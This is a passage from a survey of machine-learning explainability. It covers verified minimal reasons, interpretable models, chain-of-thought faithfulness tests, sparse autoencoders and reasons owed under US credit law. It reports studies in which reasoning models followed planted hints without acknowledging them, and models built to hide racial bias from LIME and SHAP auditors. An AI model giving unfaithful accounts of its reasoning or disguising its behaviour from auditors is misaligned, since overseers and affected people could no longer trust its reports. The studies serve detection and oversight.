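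For neural networks, the main obstacle is computation. Many networks are built from units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on otherwise. A verifier (a solver for networks) may have to split the problem in two for every unit whose sign is uncertain, so in the worst case each such unit doubles the work. The established procedure also needs one check per feature. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) uses a different kind of explanation that needs only one check, but its running time rises more steeply with network depth. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) simplifies the network first and can handle much larger models than comparable methods, but it still depends on verification, which remains limited for the best current models.

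In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) measured the length of reasons and the time needed to find them. The table gives the average of each for images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1.

| Units in the network | Permitted change per pixel | Pixels in the reason | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
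| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 248 | 45 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 452 | 4 hours |

The permitted change differs between rows, so the table does not isolate the effect of network size. The largest network has 17.2 million parameters and was among the largest handled this way in 2025. Each small colour photograph took seven hours. The network's developers had trained it to resist small perturbations, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to verify.

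A reason that contains 452 of 784 pixels is hardly an explanation, and it may not be minimal. For the two larger networks, the verifier never found a changed image with a different output, so each pixel stayed in the reason only because its check reached the 60-second limit. De Palma and colleagues therefore suggest leaving undecided pixels free during later checks and reporting them separately. On the largest network, this took about 74 minutes and gave 207 pixels for which the verifier found a change of output and 249 undecided pixels.

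Boumazouza and colleagues free many features at once. For each wrong class $i$, their program FAME computes an upper limit on how far that class's score can rise above the right one's. The limit is a sum of a baseline $b_i$ and a term $c_{ij}$ for each freed feature $j$. Freeing a whole set $A$ is safe if

$$\max_i \Bigl( b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \Bigr) \le 0$$

We can apply the same idea to the bank's model, letting income change by up to £10,000 and history by up to one year. The applicant is 15 points short of a loan, and the interaction can add at most 2 points, so the baseline is −13. Freeing income adds 10 and freeing history adds 11. Either one alone leaves the total below zero, but together they bring it to +8, so the program could free one feature but not both. Because the limits are cautious, the program can keep a feature that a more exact check would free. In 2026, Boumazouza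 and colleagues used this method to produce what they describe as the first such explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on small colour photographs. None of these results come close to covering language models, which have billions of parameters.

### Accepting a probability instead of a proof

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, offer a guarantee that takes less computation and applies to any explanation that consists of a set of features. They keep those features, blank out the rest, and restore up to $r$ of the missing ones at random. The stability rate $\tau_r$ is the probability that the prediction stays the same. In one of their examples, the image regions chosen by LIME were enough for a network to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but restoring three more regions changed the prediction to coral reef.

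Estimating $\tau_r$ takes only random trials, like direct queries about a model's behaviour. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to run

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

trials. An error of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738, however large the model is and however many features it has. An earlier method guaranteed that no small addition would change the prediction, but only for a smoothed model that averages predictions over randomly masked inputs. Heavy smoothing makes a model less accurate, and the guarantee does not apply to the original.

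Random trials take less computation than a proof, but they can't rule out exceptions. If 299 trials all preserve the prediction, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the possible additions would change it. Suppose an image has 100 regions, the explanation names 20, and we may restore up to five of the others. There are about 25.7 million ways to do this, so a 1% limit still allows roughly 257,000 that could change the prediction.

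The guarantee is also narrower than that of a minimal reason. It covers only inputs in which each missing feature is either blank or at its actual value, so it depends on what counts as blank. Stability is also measured against the prediction for the masked input, which may differ from the original prediction. For the model $x_1 \text{ and } (x_2 \text{ or } x_3)$ at (1, 1, 0), let blank mean 0 and let the explanation contain only $x_3$. The model outputs 0 for the masked input and for every input with one more feature restored, so the explanation is stable for $r = 1$, although the original prediction is 1. A user should therefore first check that the features in the explanation reproduce the original prediction.

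### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

One way to avoid the heavy computation needed to explain a complicated model exactly is to build an interpretable model instead. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

Rudin starts by claiming that a post-hoc explanation cannot match a complicated model everywhere. If it did, we could use the explanation to make the decisions and discard the model. This is a strong argument against surrogates, but it does not apply to a minimal reason, which can be exactly true because it covers only the inputs that share certain values.

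Her next premise is that even a correct explanation may omit too much to be useful. A saliency map can highlight nearly the same part of a photograph as evidence for a husky and for a flute, so we can know which parts of an image affect a network's output without knowing what the network computes from them. The reason with 452 pixels supports this premise, because a reader learns almost nothing from it even though its proof is sound.

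She then argues that these failings matter most in high-stakes decisions, where people have to check a calculation and combine it with facts missing from the data. A judge who cannot see how COMPAS calculates a score cannot easily tell whether it already accounts for the seriousness of the current charge, or whether somebody mistyped the defendant's record. The judge could check both if the score came from a short list of rules.

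Rudin's last premise is that interpretable models usually don't have to make much worse predictions, at least when the data consist of meaningful features. If they did, her argument would still fail. Her best-known example is a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She also argues that a dataset often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that if there are enough of them, one is likely to be simple.

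Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, describe the question of accuracy as an open debate, and the answer varies with the type of data. In Thackshanaramana's comparison on tabular data, logistic regressions made 26 to 35 more errors per thousand cases than tree ensembles, which gives a rough idea of the accuracy lost. With a gap that small, an interpretable model can still win on some datasets, but the difference is large enough to matter to a bank. The comparison also left out the models most favourable to Rudin's position, such as those that add up a separate curve for each feature.

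The premise is much weaker for photographs and text. A single pixel or word has little fixed meaning, and the most accurate models are large neural networks that nobody can follow step by step. Rudin points to image networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training photographs. A person can inspect those comparisons, but a deep network still determines which parts count as similar. Garouani and colleagues favour adding symbolic rules to a network during training. This can constrain what the network learns but does not make all its weights readable.

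### When a simple model is too large to read

A regression with 10,000 features belongs to a family that people routinely call interpretable, yet nobody can take in 10,000 weights. In December 2025, Merry, Riddle and Warren, in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, proposed a criterion that separates such cases. They represent a model as a graph of calculations and require two kinds of coverage:

- **Structural coverage:** every part of the graph belongs to some piece with a stated function, and there is evidence that the statement is true.
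- **Compositional coverage:** wherever pieces meet, a further statement describes how they combine, again with evidence, until one statement covers the whole model.

A model that meets both requirements is inherently explainable, but one that doesn't might still be explainable in another way. A regression with five features easily meets both. The regression with 10,000 has structural coverage, since each weight describes its own feature's effect, but "all 10,000 features add up" doesn't give a reader a useful picture of the whole model. It could meet both requirements if the features fell into meaningful groups, such as demographic facts and laboratory results.

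Merry and colleagues apply the criterion to PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. It has 12 predictors and three interactions. Their explanation has 12 statements about single predictors, four about groups of predictors and one about the whole model. According to one statement, each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7% to 8%. This figure cannot be right for every patient because PREDICT also contains an interaction between age and diabetes, which shows why describing the parts separately is not enough.

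They also argue that dense neural networks fail in practice. A network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, and therefore about $10^{101}$ possible sets of connections in which to look for meaningful pieces. A better argument than this count is that a dense network has no obvious boundaries between pieces, and a piece may have no function that anyone can state. The count alone does not prove that the search is hard, because a model with 336 features has just as many possible sufficient sets, and freeing one feature at a time finds a minimal one with 336 checks.

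The criterion is meant to replace the intuition that "we know it when we see it", but its last step still relies partly on that intuition. An explanation counts only if its audience can understand it and accepts the evidence, and Merry and colleagues treat readers' acceptance of the PREDICT case as support for their framework. A regulator who adopted the test would still have to decide whose understanding counts. However, the test requires a developer to write down specific claims about every part of the model, and others can then check those claims.

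### When readable weights mislead

Merry and colleagues point out that an inherently explainable model can still be wrong about the world. Readers can also misinterpret a correct model. In the suppressor example, a doctor could take the negative weight for age to mean that age protects against the disease.

Readable models can also show conditions that a decision didn't require. Suppose a decision tree computes $x_1 \text{ and } (x_2 \text{ or } x_3)$ by testing $x_3$ first. For the input (1, 1, 0), its path is "$x_3 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$, $x_1 = 1$, so the output is 1". Every step is accurate, but the first condition is unnecessary. Someone refused a loan by such a tree might spend months trying to change a condition that made no difference.

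A minimal reason leaves out the unnecessary condition, and in simple models it is quick to find. Létoffé and colleagues note that fast algorithms exist for several families of models. In a linear model, we can let more and more features vary, starting with those that could move the score least towards the other decision, and stop just before their combined effect could change the decision. The features that remain fixed form a shortest possible reason. We can therefore give an applicant an exact reason even for a decision by the regression with 10,000 features, although that reason may be long and nobody can read the model as a whole.

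## Explanations of language models: stated reasons and internal features

Large language models have far too many parameters for today's proofs of minimal reasons, and nobody can follow their calculations directly. People who want to know why such a model gave an answer mostly rely on two other kinds of explanation. The first is the reason the model states in words. Suppose the bank asks a language model to assess its refused applicant, and the model recommends refusal and gives the short account history as its reason. This implies that the account history determined the recommendation. The second kind interprets the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each word or part of a word. Researchers who offer this kind claim that particular patterns in those numbers stand for concepts the model uses.

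A model can state its reasons after the answer or in a chain of thought, which is reasoning it writes out before answering. A chain of thought isn't strictly post-hoc, because the model uses it as part of the input when computing the answer. Either kind of explanation can be false. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers use people's judgements of how explanations should look to train models to explain themselves, although those people cannot see how the models work. Such training rewards plausible explanations, so anyone who relies on a stated reason is assuming that it is also faithful.

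### Planting a hint

The most common test changes the input and checks whether the stated reasons mention the change. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied it to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer, for instance a remark that a Stanford professor believes it.
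3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The hints changed the answer in 20% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. Among the 10,276 cases with hints in words, a language model acting as judge found that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size poorly predicted it. A second classifier, which first searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three judges, gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

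| Source of the hint | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The expected answer in an automatic grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models acknowledge social pressure less often than rule-breaking, but this pattern depends on the classifier. The professor hint has the highest acknowledgment rate under the keyword search, which accepts any mention of the professor's belief, and the second-lowest under the judge, which has to decide whether the reasoning depended on that belief.

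A separate keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt asked for exactly one answer, and a bare letter leaves no room for reasons. Either way, a person who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

### What passing and failing mean

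If a model's stated reasons are meant to identify what determined its answer, a failed test shows that they are unfaithful, because the hint changed the answer and the model didn't mention it. A passed test shows much less, because it covers only the hint that the researcher planted. The other stated reasons may still be false, and the model may mention the hint but describe its effect incorrectly.

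Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute even the first conclusion. They argue that a short text cannot list everything that influenced a large network, so a chain of thought that omits an influence may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In their main experiments with three small models, at least 80% of influenced cases failed the hint test in every setting. In one of their further tests on these failures, they replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the chain of thought had affected those answers.

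They also separated two routes by which a hint can act. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and chain of thought $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the hint. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

averaged over questions. Suppose the hinted answer normally has a probability of 10%. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 30%, while leaving out the hint but using the new reasoning raises it to 50%. The direct effect is then 20 points and the indirect effect 40. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three models, even though the judge had found no mention of the hint in the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests one way this could happen: a hint may introduce a slight bias that builds up silently over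 many sentences. Restarting the model from different points in its reasoning can help locate it.

These results show that a chain of thought can influence an answer without mentioning the hint, just as a biased argument can persuade a jury without revealing the bias. They don't show that the chain of thought accurately describes what influenced the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this reached nearly 90% for one model at $k = 16$, which they consider evidence of incompleteness. But a model that mentions the hint in only one sample out of eight would score $1 - (7/8)^{16}$, or 88%, and someone who reads a single reply would still see no mention of the hint seven times out of eight. Their broader point still holds in a narrower form. If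 a hint tipped the decision, "the short history counted against the applicant" can still be true, but "the short history is why the model recommended refusal" would be false.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Hint tests work only on models that hints can sway, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, expect this weakness to disappear as models improve. They test instead whether a stated reason helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions based mostly on real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted the answer for another record that differed in at most two characteristics, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

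$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

An explanation that raises observers' prediction accuracy from 70% to 79% scores 0.3, because it adds 9 of the 30 missing points. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. In 5% to 15% of cases, however, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve into the men when the sexes were swapped.

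People could be skeptical of the positive result because any sensible explanation might help an observer, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by substituting explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. For the GPT-5 family, the scores were 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, so explanations from models with no access to the explained model's calculations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

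The remaining advantage supports privileged access, the idea that a model can report facts about itself that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. But the comparison doesn't establish this, because the substitute explanations came from models that had answered the same question, not from outsiders who had studied the explained model's answers to many other questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports evidence against privileged access. Models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, than at predicting that of other models.

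Some stated reasons are easier to check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks ten open-weight models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, and then runs them on the edited text. Each edit takes one query to verify, like the claim that £45,000 would get the borrower a loan. But the query tests only that edit, and an edit that changes the answer may not reveal why the model gave its original one.

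### Sparse autoencoders as added models

Researchers who don't want to rely on the model's own words can examine its activations. Single activations are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts. It rewrites an activation vector $h$ as

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j + b + e$$

where each $d_j$ is a learned direction, $z_j$ is its weight, $b$ is a constant and $e$ is the error. Most of the weights are zero for any one input. The standard version learns by minimising the average of $\lVert e \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many or large weights. Researchers then look at the texts that give a direction its highest weights and describe what they have in common, such as legal language. They call these directions features too, but they are internal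 features, unlike the input variables that attributions score.

The autoencoder is a surrogate for the explained model's activations, and its list of directions is not part of that model. Using it adds the assumptions that concepts combine by addition, that only a few are active at once, and that the researcher has chosen a suitable number of directions, $m$.

The last two can create a concept. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the network adds (1, 0) if a text is French and (0, 1) if it is formal. A formal French text gives (1, 1). With two directions of length 1, the autoencoder can represent this text using weights of 1 and 1. With a third, it can learn a "formal French" direction, (0.71, 0.71), and use a single weight of 1.41. The error is zero either way, but the sum of the weights falls from 2 to 1.41, so training favours a combined concept that the network never represented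 separately.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on random choices in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 directions on the same part of the model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of those the model really uses.

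### Controls with random networks and random directions

Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so researchers can't check the learned directions against them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A small error $e$ is therefore poor evidence that the autoencoder has found the right concepts.

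For real models, researchers often score descriptions of features automatically. One language model describes a feature from examples, and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters after replacing the weights with random numbers, much as Adebayo and colleagues did to test saliency maps. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models.

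The descriptions may still be accurate, because a random network can preserve patterns that are already in the text, and a feature may respond to one particular word. But the score doesn't show that the model learned the concept. Heap and colleagues found that features from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, which suggests that they were more abstract, while features from random networks did not. They also cite earlier work on one-layer language models and on chess in which trained networks clearly did better than random ones.

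Korznikov and colleagues used a different control, keeping the trained language model but restricting what the autoencoder could learn. The table shows how much variance each version explained and how well it let researchers change one fact in the model's output without changing others. The two columns come from different types of autoencoder.

| Version of the autoencoder | Explained variance | Editing score |
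|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions stay close to random starting points | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Rule for activating features fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The claim that the baselines match trained autoencoders rests on the second row, where the directions are only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a learned part 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. With 2,304 activations in this layer, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. The versions with completely random parts did clearly worse on both measures in the table, though they came close on some others. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders,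 "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Changing an activation

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can accept that the features are uncertain and treat them as hypotheses. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes this view and requires explanations to be testable through controlled experiments. The most direct experiment is to change an activation and run the rest of the model.

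Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, give a general formula for activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another:

$$\text{effect} = \Delta\bigl(M(x),\; M(x;\, h_{\ell,t}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x'))\bigr)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x$ the original input, $x'$ an alternative input, $h_{\ell,t}$ the activation at layer $\ell$ and word position $t$, and $\Delta$ a measure of the difference between two outputs. Let $x$ be "Paris is the capital of" and $x'$ be "Rome is the capital of". If copying the activation for "Rome" into the run on $x$ changes the next word from "France" to "Italy", that activation can determine which country the model names here.

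Such a result is as certain as a direct query, and it needs no autoencoder. But its interpretation depends on the choice of alternative input, location and measure of difference. Backup components can also hide an effect, as redundant features do in deletion tests. And real inputs may never produce the combination of activations being tested.

Editing through an autoencoder adds another difficulty. In the test that Korznikov and colleagues used, a program learns which of the autoencoder's features for "Paris" to replace with those for "Tokyo" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. With tens of thousands of features available, the program can find a combination that works even if no single feature matches a concept in the model. A successful edit therefore shows what the chosen combination does, but not that the autoencoder has divided the activations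 into the model's own concepts.

### Building models that can explain themselves faithfully

In 2024, Madsen and colleagues proposed training general-purpose models so that they can be explained faithfully, and described three ways to do it. They argued that researchers should do this instead of choosing between explaining finished models and restricting models to simple designs.

The first remedy is to train a model together with an explanation method, rewarding both accurate predictions and faithful explanations. But the explainer can learn to encode the answer in its explanation. For example, an explainer that picks one word from each film review could pick "the" for every bad review and "and" for every good one. The predictor would learn this code, so the chosen words would seem sufficient for the prediction even though they explain nothing about the review.

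The second remedy is to make faithfulness measurable. If developers also train the model on inputs with parts removed, the inputs in a deletion test resemble its training data, and a program can search for the explanation with the best deletion score. Researchers had already done this with language models such as RoBERTa. The test can still give misleading results when the input contains redundant words.

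The third is to train models to explain themselves in words, but Madsen and colleagues knew of no way to make these explanations faithful. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) has since tested a method that rewards a chain of thought if it helps another model predict the trained model's answer to a changed question. If the reasoning doesn't help, the model rewrites it, for example to state that a hint influenced the answer, and trains on the successful rewrites. With hints, this added 35 points to a measure that combines detecting real influence and avoiding false alarms. With ordinary related questions, prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points. The training also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one, so the models may have learned a fairly narrow way of reporting influences.

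Li and colleagues trained models to describe internal features and to predict the results of changing an activation or deleting part of an input. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained to describe that model's features scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with existing descriptions, compared with 70 for the similarly sized Qwen3-8B. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, but 74 once the researchers had aligned its activations with those of Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the advantage of self-description may therefore come from sharing the same internal format. The existing descriptions came from a sparse autoencoder, so the agreement scores depend on its assumptions. The predictions about changed activations and inputs can be judged against a firmer standard, because researchers can make the change and see what the model does.

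Training a model to explain itself can also change the model, so its explanations might go out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some encouragement. As a model's behaviour changed during training, its explanations matched the new behaviour more closely than they matched the fixed examples it was learning from.

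## Reasons owed to the people affected

Law in the United States and the European Union entitles people to reasons for some automated decisions, and the organisation that made the decision usually supplies them. A bank that refuses a loan risks a complaint or a lawsuit if its explanation reveals discrimination, so it gains from an explanation that nobody can contest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call such a context adversarial. In a cooperative context, such as debugging, the producer and the reader of an explanation both want it to be as informative as possible. A developer who finds that two explanation methods disagree can investigate, but a bank can send the applicant whichever explanation it prefers.

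### Choosing among defensible explanations

Bordt and colleagues start from what lawmakers want explanations to do, which is to help people to decide whether to trust a system, to contest a decision or to do better next time. A false explanation helps with none of these. Someone who has to explain their decisions to the same people for years has a reason to be truthful, because others will eventually notice the errors. An applicant refused by a bank usually gets one explanation and cannot test it, so the bank lacks that incentive.

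They then argue that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason. Explanation methods measure different quantities, and nothing in the model determines which quantity is the reason. An examiner can therefore reject an explanation that has no connection to the model, but cannot determine which of two plausible explanations is correct.

The provider of an explanation has many choices. Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods disagree, and each method has settings that change its explanation. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. The provider also chooses the model. A linear regression and a random forest trained on diabetes data agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP explained the two models differently for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast cancer data, a linear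 regression had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error had none. The provider may also choose the reference data. In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing someone with everybody instead of with their own group moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a provider can pick whichever defensible explanation suits it, without tampering with anything. They go too far in claiming that no true reason exists, since narrow statements such as counterfactuals can be true. But their conclusion still holds, because the bank can choose among true statements. Our refused borrower would have qualified with either an income of £45,000 or a little over 16 more months of account history. If the bank feared a challenge to its use of account history, perhaps from recent immigrants,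 it could mention only income without saying anything false. A regulator could prescribe the explanation method, its settings and the reference, but the bank would still choose the model, and an examiner would find it hard to object to its choice of one accurate model over another.

Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to ignore the explanations. Checking whether an explanation matches the model requires querying the model, and an examiner who can do that can test its decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. This argument is persuasive for a regulator but less so for a borrower, who cannot query the model and might learn from the bank's letter that its records contain a debt that isn't theirs. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

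### A biased model that looks innocent

A dishonest provider can go beyond selective choice by exploiting the fact that many of the altered copies LIME and SHAP rely on look unlike any real case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that used only race to classify real defendants, or only gender to classify real loan applicants, but switched to harmless features when they detected an altered copy.

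In the simplest version of the disguise, LIME ranked a harmless feature first for every defendant in the COMPAS test data. The disguise worked less well against SHAP, but SHAP still failed to rank race first for between 67% and 84% of defendants, depending on the version. The disguise against SHAP also had a drawback, because it changed between 9% and 25% of the decisions about real cases in the three datasets.

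SHAP's calculations were correct here, because the models did respond to the harmless features when given artificial inputs. Comparing the outcomes of Black defendants with those of everyone else would have revealed the discrimination, because the original model labelled every Black defendant high-risk and nobody else. Recorded decisions are safer evidence than queries in such a case, since a model that can detect LIME's altered copies might also detect those an auditor submits.

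*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) presents one defence, which compares the model's output for each altered copy with its outputs for the most similar real cases. If the model accepts a copy but refuses nearly all the real applicants who resemble it, the model may have been built to treat the two differently. The method detected the disguise for both LIME and SHAP and recovered the hidden features. However, the auditor needs an independent collection of realistic cases, and the tests assume that the company does not know which explanation method the auditor will use.

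Other defences make the altered copies more realistic, so that a model can't recognise them as easily. One, a variant of LIME, works only with discrete data and needs experts to specify by hand which combinations are possible. *SHLIME* (2025) combines LIME and SHAP to make concealed bias easier to detect. None of these defences rules out new ways of concealing bias. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, cites a proof by Aïvodji and colleagues that a provider can make an unfair model look fair to an auditor who relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model, even if the model's predictions are public.

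### Checking an explanation from outside

Customers who distrust a bank might pool their letters and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many letters they would need. They treat an explanation for person $x$ as a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to match the model $f$ within a region $R_x$ around that person. Its error, and the share of people whose explanations have an error of at least $\gamma$, are

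$$L(x) = \Pr_{x'}\bigl[g_x(x') \ne f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr], \qquad L_\gamma = \Pr_x\bigl[L(x) \ge \gamma\bigr]$$

To estimate these, the customers need several people in the same region, and smaller regions require more letters. Suppose an explanation gives a range for each of ten independent features, and each range covers a fifth of the population. Only about one person in ten million falls within all ten ranges, so the customers would need roughly ten million letters to expect one other person in the region.

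Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outsiders who see only decisions and explanations cannot audit explanations of models with many features. An auditor with more access might be able to, for instance by choosing test cases inside the region where an explanation should hold. The analysis covers LIME, gradients and anchors but not SHAP, which doesn't specify such a region. An explanation needs a small error within its region, but that isn't enough, because a rule can match the model there and still mislead people in some other way.

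*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of check, based on cryptography. The bank first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision it then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the applicant that the bank ran an agreed version of LIME on the committed model but discloses nothing else about the weights. The applicant contributes to the random number behind LIME's samples, so the bank cannot keep sampling until it likes the result. For the neural networks tested, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds.

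The proof stops a bank from making decisions with one model and explaining a different one, but it cannot make LIME's explanations faithful. If the committed model is built to fool LIME, like the one Slack and colleagues built, LIME will produce an explanation that hides the model's bias, and the proof will still be valid.

### American credit notices

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. According to Shanklin and colleagues, this duty was meant to make lenders less likely to discriminate and to help applicants learn where they fell short or find errors in their records. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to notify applicants of the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, normally within 30 days of a complete application.

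The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official interpretation of it, *Comment for 1002.9*. Under this interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if its connection with repayment is unclear. But the lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason. The CFPB also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A notice can therefore be accurate and still give an applicant little to act on.

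The regulation does not require a particular method for selecting the reasons. It allows a lender to choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for income and 12 for account history, people who only just passed average 20 and 18, and all applicants average 22 and 28. Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant's larger shortfall is in income, by 10 points to 6. Compared with all applicants, it is in account history, by 16 points to 12. Both methods assume that every factor has its own score, which is not true of a model with interactions.

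Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for such models, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose an approved reference applicant.
3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value, using the reference applicant's values for absent factors.
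4. Name the factors with the largest values in the notice.

The Wells Fargo researchers' example uses a strong reference applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature, although the procedure allows other choices. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why a person was not approved rather than why they fell short of excellence. The regulation's comparison with people who just passed supports this.

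Their recommendation narrows the choice but still leaves more than one possible comparison. In our bank's model, an applicant with an income of £45,000 and two years of history just qualifies, and so does one with £30,000 and about three years and four months. Our borrower differs from the first only in income and from the second only in history, so the explanation attributes the refusal entirely to income or entirely to history, depending on which applicant is used for comparison.

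### When factors act together

Shanklin and colleagues also show that the Shapley step can direct an applicant to the wrong part of their record. In their example, the score is the logarithm of the odds of default, so higher is worse. A short credit history and high utilisation (using a large share of the available credit) add 4 to the score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

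| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in score if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help most, because it would remove the whole joint effect and divide the odds of default by about 55. If the applicant is 3.5 above the limit for approval, correcting the utilisation figure alone would secure the loan, but correcting delinquency or inquiries alone would not. The notice gives the applicant no reason to check the utilisation figure, even if it was a reporting error.

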